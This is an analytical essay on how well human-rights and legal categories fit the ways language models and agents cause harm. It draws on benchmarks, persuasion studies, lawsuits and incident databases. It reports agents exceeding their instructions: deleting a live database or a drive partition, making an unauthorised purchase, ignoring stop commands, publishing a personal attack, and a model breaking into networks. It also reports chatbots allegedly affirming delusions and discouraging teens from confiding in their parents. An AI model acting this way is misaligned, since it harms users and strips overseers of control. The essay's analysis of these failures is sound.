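Knowing the law is a separate skill from weighing rights. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* reports a pilot of HumRightsBench, which tests legal reasoning about the right to water. In one scenario, people in a poor settlement walk for hours to contaminated water sources while the state spends its budget on industrial projects. The models had to identify the type of failure, choose the applicable legal rule, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies.

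Gemini 3 did best, with 57.7% overall. GPT-5 scored 53.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.8% and the much smaller Qwen 3.5-9B scored 33.9%. Claude chose the right rule 77.4% of the time, but no model passed the ranking task more than 24% of the time. This gap may not show that models know the law but can't apply it, because the ranking task, as the paper acknowledges, tested little beyond recall and set a high bar for a correct answer.

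The pilot also shows how hard it is to write an answer key for human rights law. Expert reviewers thought that some scenarios involved several failures at once, so the question was changed to ask which failure was most present. Three of the nine scenarios received no expert ratings. When two people judged whether proposed remedies were adequate, they agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the models' low scores may therefore reflect questions on which experts would also disagree.

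Newer models are better at recognising when someone formally has a right but can't exercise it in practice. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) contains 400 requests for help, written as if from people in situations that human rights bodies have documented. The requests don't state the obstacle each person faces. In one, a foreign student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban may tell her to apply for an emergency visa.

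All 15 models scored higher for understanding people's situations than for advising on them. On a five-point scale, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for advice the person could follow, but no model averaged more than 3.1 for the safety of its advice. Another model assigned the scores, which agreed well with those of people from the regions concerned. A stateless person may have a right to police protection and still risk detention by asking for it, so a model trained to name the right and recommend the official remedy could endanger that person.

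## Whether borrowed categories match how models cause harm

Even a model with thorough knowledge of human rights law could miss a harm that the law does not describe. A model can contribute to harm in at least five ways, and in some of them nobody intends harm.

| Route to harm | Invented example | When the company could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift to a malicious user | A man who could not have made a bomb alone makes one with a model's help | At the request, if it is specific enough |
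| Automation at scale | A campaign holds a million conversations with voters in a week | As the volume on an account builds up |
| Harm to the user in conversation | A user comes to trust a chatbot's view of his illness over his doctor's | Over weeks of chats |
| An agent's own unauthorised or mistaken action | An agent told to tidy a folder empties it | Just before the action, if something makes it pause |
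| Effects visible only across many users | A model advises women to ask for slightly lower salaries than men | Only by comparing many answers |

Usage policies deal best with uplift, because it involves a user who is doing something wrong. International categories fit each route differently.

### Aiding a gunman

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI cites that shooting and alleges that people who later committed violence in other states had also got information from ChatGPT, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks*. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* quotes the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, as saying that mass shooters had been "aided and abetted". These are allegations, and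 OpenAI's liability is for a court to decide.

Aiding and abetting is also the nearest international category. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined it as assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on a crime, given by someone who knows that it helps. The substantial-effect requirement resembles uplift. A chatbot probably adds very little by repeating what is printed on a box of ammunition, but it adds a lot if it solves a problem the attacker could not.

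However, the tribunal's definition leaves out most of what a company needs. International courts use it for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, so an attack on one campus would not normally come before them. The helper must also know that the help contributes to a crime, and it is unclear what knowing would mean for a model. Most importantly, judges assess the effect of the help after the crime, while a company has to estimate it beforehand. For a weapons task, the company can compare people who have the model with people who don't. That comparison works poorly for ordinary facts such as a building's opening hours, which could help a gunman but would show no uplift in a test because anyone can look them up.

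### Persuasion at scale

Some harms depend more on how many times a model can do the same thing than on any one request. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

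The models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Speed and length seem to explain the difference. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made a model write at the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

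In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a professional canvasser. Canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a conversation about something else did, and Claude raised 21.3 pence more.

The closest international text concerns elections. In 1996 the Human Rights Committee wrote that voters should be able to form opinions without violence, threats, inducement or "manipulative interference of any kind". This wording covers a party that bribes voters, and probably one whose chatbot pretends to be a neighbour. It is much less clear whether the wording covers a party whose openly labelled chatbot argues for a tax cut, since the Committee also protects the freedom to campaign. Each conversation would be ordinary canvassing, but a million 14-minute conversations would take one human canvasser more than a century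 of full-time work.

Persuasiveness also doesn't distinguish good causes from bad ones. The technique that raised money for Save the Children would also work for a fake charity. Treaties on fraud cover the fake charity, but they don't cover a campaign whose organizers make careless claims they believe to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell which were which. A company could therefore do more good by checking the accuracy of automated campaigns than by defining manipulation. It could also limit the length and speed of replies for accounts that hold large numbers of persuasive conversations with strangers. Applying that limit to everyone would make the model far less useful for work such as homework and contracts.

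The models' average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, while most voters would ignore a stranger's messages. The experiments are strong evidence that models can argue more persuasively than experts in text, but weaker evidence that they could swing an election. An effect that fades within months could still matter, though, if a campaign reached voters in the final week.

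### The lawsuits over delusions and suicide

The user is the victim when a chatbot deepens a delusion or encourages a suicide. In November, Fortune (2025) reported seven lawsuits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager. The plaintiffs alleged wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence, claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no history of mental illness.

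States then sued too. Florida asked the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers and that its marketing and sale of ChatGPT are a public nuisance, according to the privacy group EPIC. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight states share the same counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so these are not eight independent investigations. California sued in November, alleging deceptive safety promises and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

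The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had told it.

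OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average doesn't refute the allegation, because it would still be under 15 minutes if 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and one used it for eight hours.

The WHO has the closest categories. ICD-11 includes delusional disorder, in which false beliefs typically last at least three months. The previous edition also included induced delusional disorder, in which a person takes on the delusions of someone close to them who is mentally ill. A user and an agreeable chatbot resemble such a pair, but the diagnosis assumed that the delusion began with the person who was already ill and spread to the other. In the lawsuits, the user often brings the belief and the chatbot allegedly agrees with it.

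Diagnoses like these could help a company recognise users who are in trouble and help researchers count them consistently, but they don't identify what the model did wrong. A man might write that his neighbours are sending him messages through the television, and the model might answer that he is right to trust his instincts. A classifier would pass this reply because it contains no method of self-harm and promotes nothing that a usage policy bans, but fifty such replies could do serious damage.

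The user has broken no rule, so closing his account would be strange, and it might leave him worse off. The company instead needs a rule for the model, such as to encourage contact with people he trusts and not to confirm a belief that seems delusional. OpenAI's section on real-world ties covers part of this.

American law fits these cases better than the WHO's classification does. Negligence concerns whether OpenAI took reasonable care, so the plaintiffs need not prove that a model meant harm or that a user misbehaved. The state suits also cite companies' promises, because consumer protection law forbids misleading people about a product's safety. If a company advertised that it complied with WHO advice on suicide and then released a model that didn't follow it, the states might be able to cite that promise too.

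### Agents that exceed their instructions

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 695 incidents from two public databases, checked each against its news reports, and sorted the breakdowns between people and agents into 12 types. An incident could belong to several types. The most common type, found in 261 incidents, was a boundary violation, in which an agent did more than the user had asked or reached something the user did not know it could reach.

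They deliberately classify the breakdown, whereas most lists of AI harms record the resulting injury. The table lists four of their incidents, each with the closest international category.

| Incident | Type of breakdown | Nearest international category | What the category misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes | Insufficient control | Damaging computer data, under the Budapest Convention | The offence requires intent, and the agent already had access |
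| OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31 | Boundary violation | None that fits | The user authorised a search but not a purchase |
| An agent whose code a volunteer had rejected published a post accusing him of discrimination | Boundary violation | Attacks on reputation, under Article 17 of the ICCPR | It identifies the injury but not how a coding task led to a personal attack |
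| An agent kept deleting emails after its user repeatedly told it to stop | Failed intervention | Loss of control, as the UN panel defines it | Little, though it does not help the user recover the emails |

The databases contain only publicly reported failures, so the numbers do not measure how often each type occurs. The types themselves look fairly reliable. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well. The team also checked 280 records that its search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, none of which required a new type.

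The main finding is that all 12 types appeared both when users were involved at every step and when agents worked largely alone, but the consequences differed. Both the model and the agent's setup affected what people could see, stop or undo. For example, a coding agent that must ask before deleting anything can make the same mistake as one that need not ask, but the user can refuse the deletion. International categories do not distinguish between these two setups, and neither do most clauses in usage policies.

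The break-in at Hugging Face also fits the borrowed categories poorly. It looks like illegal access, but that offence requires intent. OpenAI did not ask the model to break in, and no court can try the model. When the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, they therefore addressed the company's lack of control, saying that an experimental model had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks "without reasonable controls or oversight". According to the Iowa Attorney General, they asked OpenAI to stop all such tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

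### Harms that no single conversation contains

Across thousands of answers, the Oversight Board's test of political requests found refusal rates of 14% for permissive places and 34% for repressive ones. No single user could have seen this pattern. Someone who made five requests of each kind would expect about one refusal in the first group and two in the second, and would probably see nothing unusual.

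This could matter more as models become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a campaign rely on the same few models, the companies that supply them could tilt the contest by deciding which positions a model will argue for. This could happen even if both sides had equal access and the companies didn't intend it.

International law has a category that fits this route well. The Human Rights Committee defines discrimination as a distinction with the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights, so nobody has to prove intent. The UN conventions on racial discrimination and discrimination against women use similar words. If a model advised women to ask for £2,000 less than equally qualified men, the difference could count as discrimination even though every answer was polite and plausible. Article 26 of the ICCPR also prohibits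 discrimination based on political opinion.

The definition doesn't settle which differences are justified. A model that argues more readily for vaccination than against it treats two opinions differently, but there may be good medical reasons for this. The Committee accepts distinctions based on reasonable and objective criteria, so the company would have to state its criteria and defend them.

This category does not belong in a usage policy, because there is no user to warn or ban. The company could instead use it to test the model, by sending thousands of pairs of prompts that differ only in the applicant's sex or the party a leaflet supports, and comparing the answers. It could then look for bias without collecting data on real users' religion or politics.

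### Requests come before injuries

These gaps have a common cause. Human rights categories are mostly defined by an injury, such as the loss of life, privacy or liberty. International crimes are usually defined by an act combined with a state of mind, such as the intent to destroy a group. When a model receives a request, no injury has happened yet, and the model cannot see the user's intent. It has only the conversation and perhaps some account history.

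Someone who asks a chatbot for a named woman's home address could be an old friend, a court official with papers to deliver, or a violent former husband. The right to privacy explains why the address matters, but it does not help the model determine who is asking. Tests of legal knowledge mostly avoid this difficulty because they describe violations that have already happened, whereas a chatbot usually has to answer before any violation has occurred. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, for instance, describes a community that already lacks clean water and asks the model to identify the violation.

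Raman and colleagues conclude from this focus on real injuries that evaluators must study a model in the setting where people use it. That is sensible advice for a hospital buying an assistant, but it is harder for the developer to follow, because one general-purpose model may be used in a hospital, a video game and a bank.

The law does not always require an injury. Incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it, and many countries punish attempts and conspiracies. But because these offences don't require an injury, they depend more heavily on proof of intent, and a model lacks intent.

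Other parts of the law do not require intent, and they offer a better model. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) notes that courts once struggled to apply the idea of a guilty mind to corporations. They developed strict liability, which applies to certain harms regardless of intent, and a doctrine that attributes employees' combined knowledge to the company. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), which cites them, treats AI agents as software and uses the law on human agents, such as brokers or employees, to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet.

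A developer could do the same with international categories. It would still aim to prevent the injury, but would replace intent with a standard of care based on whether a careful person who knew only what is in the conversation would help. Under this standard, a model could often help with part of a request. If asked for the woman's address, it could explain how courts deliver papers or how to send a message through a mutual friend. This would delay the court official a little but keep the address from the former husband.

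### The general-purpose criterion in a chat

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a hard test of whether a definition based on purpose can work for a model. Under its general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose.

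Without the criterion, governments would have to ban useful chemicals or leave dangerous ones unregulated. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The criterion permits its use in water treatment and prohibits its use as a weapon. The criterion also covers unlisted chemicals, which matters more now that software can propose new ones. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a drug-design program had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, many of them new.

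The convention also partly addresses uplift. Its first article forbids states to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits, and states must extend its prohibitions to people and companies on their territory. Technical advice can be assistance, so the clause describes what a company wants its model to avoid, but it doesn't specify how much help counts as assistance.

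The criterion is much harder to apply to a conversation than to a factory. An inspector can visit the factory, measure its stock and ask who buys the product. A model asked how chlorine injures the lungs has none of this evidence. The question might come from a nurse, a novelist, a swimming pool manager or an attacker, and an attacker can easily claim to be a nurse.

The part about types and quantities is more useful than the part about intent because it relies on something observable. A waterworks that stores more chlorine than it could ever use is suspect, whatever explanation its manager gives. In a chat, the equivalent test would be whether the requested detail fits the stated purpose. A nurse needs to know the symptoms and treatment of chlorine exposure, but not how to spread the gas through a crowd. A model could detect that mismatch without guessing the user's intent.

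The adaptation has limits. An attacker could spread the questions over several accounts so that each account's questions looked reasonable. Some honest users, such as scientists who develop protective equipment, need dangerous details, and the convention expressly permits their work. Quantity also matters less for information than for chemicals, because someone who has a recipe can use it any number of times.

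For the most dangerous production steps, a company may reasonably help only customers whose identity and work it has checked. The model would then refuse some requests for work that the convention permits. These refusals don't make the borrowed definition wrong, because the convention defines what counts as a weapon, and the company must also decide how much risk to accept when it doesn't know who is asking.

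### Google's comparison of two taxonomies

*Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a Google experiment that tested whether human rights would give agents better guidance than a list of conventional AI risks. Two auto-raters, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, assessed 100 simulated agent failures under two taxonomies. One was based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and core principles of human rights law. The other was AIR 2024, which Zeng, Klyman and colleagues compiled from company and government policies.

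In one simulated case, an inventor has designed a self-locking surgical suture and asks an agent to search for earlier inventions like it. The agent overlooks a description in a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that the inventor can patent the design. The auto-raters noticed the mistake under both frameworks, but their explanations and advice differed.

| | AIR 2024 | Human rights taxonomy |
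|---|---|---|
| The problem | Advice in a heavily regulated industry, with a risk of business liability | A restrictive patent could limit affordable access to a medical device, and so affect the right to health |
| Advice to the agent | Call the findings preliminary, add a legal disclaimer and recommend a patent attorney | Suggest clinical, toxicological and legal experts, and licences that protect access in poorer places |

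Vazquez Llorente and colleagues see this as evidence that human rights direct a model's attention to people other than the user, while other taxonomies may only teach it to avoid liability. The example supports that view, because a patient in a poor country has no part in the conversation and AIR 2024's feedback never mentions her.

But neither framework produced the most useful correction, that the agent should have searched Japanese sources or told the inventor it hadn't. In the classification by Wang and colleagues, the case would probably count as an undetected failure, which points much more directly to a remedy. The human rights feedback is also selective. The Universal Declaration protects an author's material interests in a scientific work as well as everyone's health, so a different auto-rater could have favoured the inventor. Some inventors would welcome advice on humanitarian licences,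 but others wouldn't see why a patent search should include a discussion of their ethics.

Two principles that the researchers wrote into the auto-raters' instructions are the more promising part of the experiment. The first is to take extra care when an action could hurt people who are already at a disadvantage. The second is irremediability, which is also a criterion for ranking harms in the UN Guiding Principles. It suits agents unusually well because they can often check beforehand whether an action can be undone, without knowing anyone's intent. Wang and colleagues describe a Google coding agent that was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Requiring agents to ask before any deletion they can't reverse would have given the user a chance to stop it.

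The experiment is weak evidence for replacing one taxonomy with the other. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues call it an exploratory proof of concept, and their article doesn't report scores, the rate of agreement between the two auto-raters, or how often the frameworks led to different advice. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a striking example is typical. The failures were also simulated, and may be tidier than real ones. Models did the judging, and in *UDHRBench* the choice of judge greatly changed how many borderline answers counted as violations.

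*UDHRBench* offers some indirect support, because it found that ordinary safety and fairness measures do not track compliance with codified rights, and that conventional filters missed the most consequential failures. A human rights taxonomy could therefore help companies find problems they currently overlook. Google's researchers did not train a model on either set of feedback, so their work does not show whether such a taxonomy would also make an agent behave better. They could test this by training two copies of a small model, one on each set, and giving both the same unfamiliar tasks. Judges who did not know how each copy was trained could then assess which one made fewer harmful mistakes and whether both still did what the user asked.
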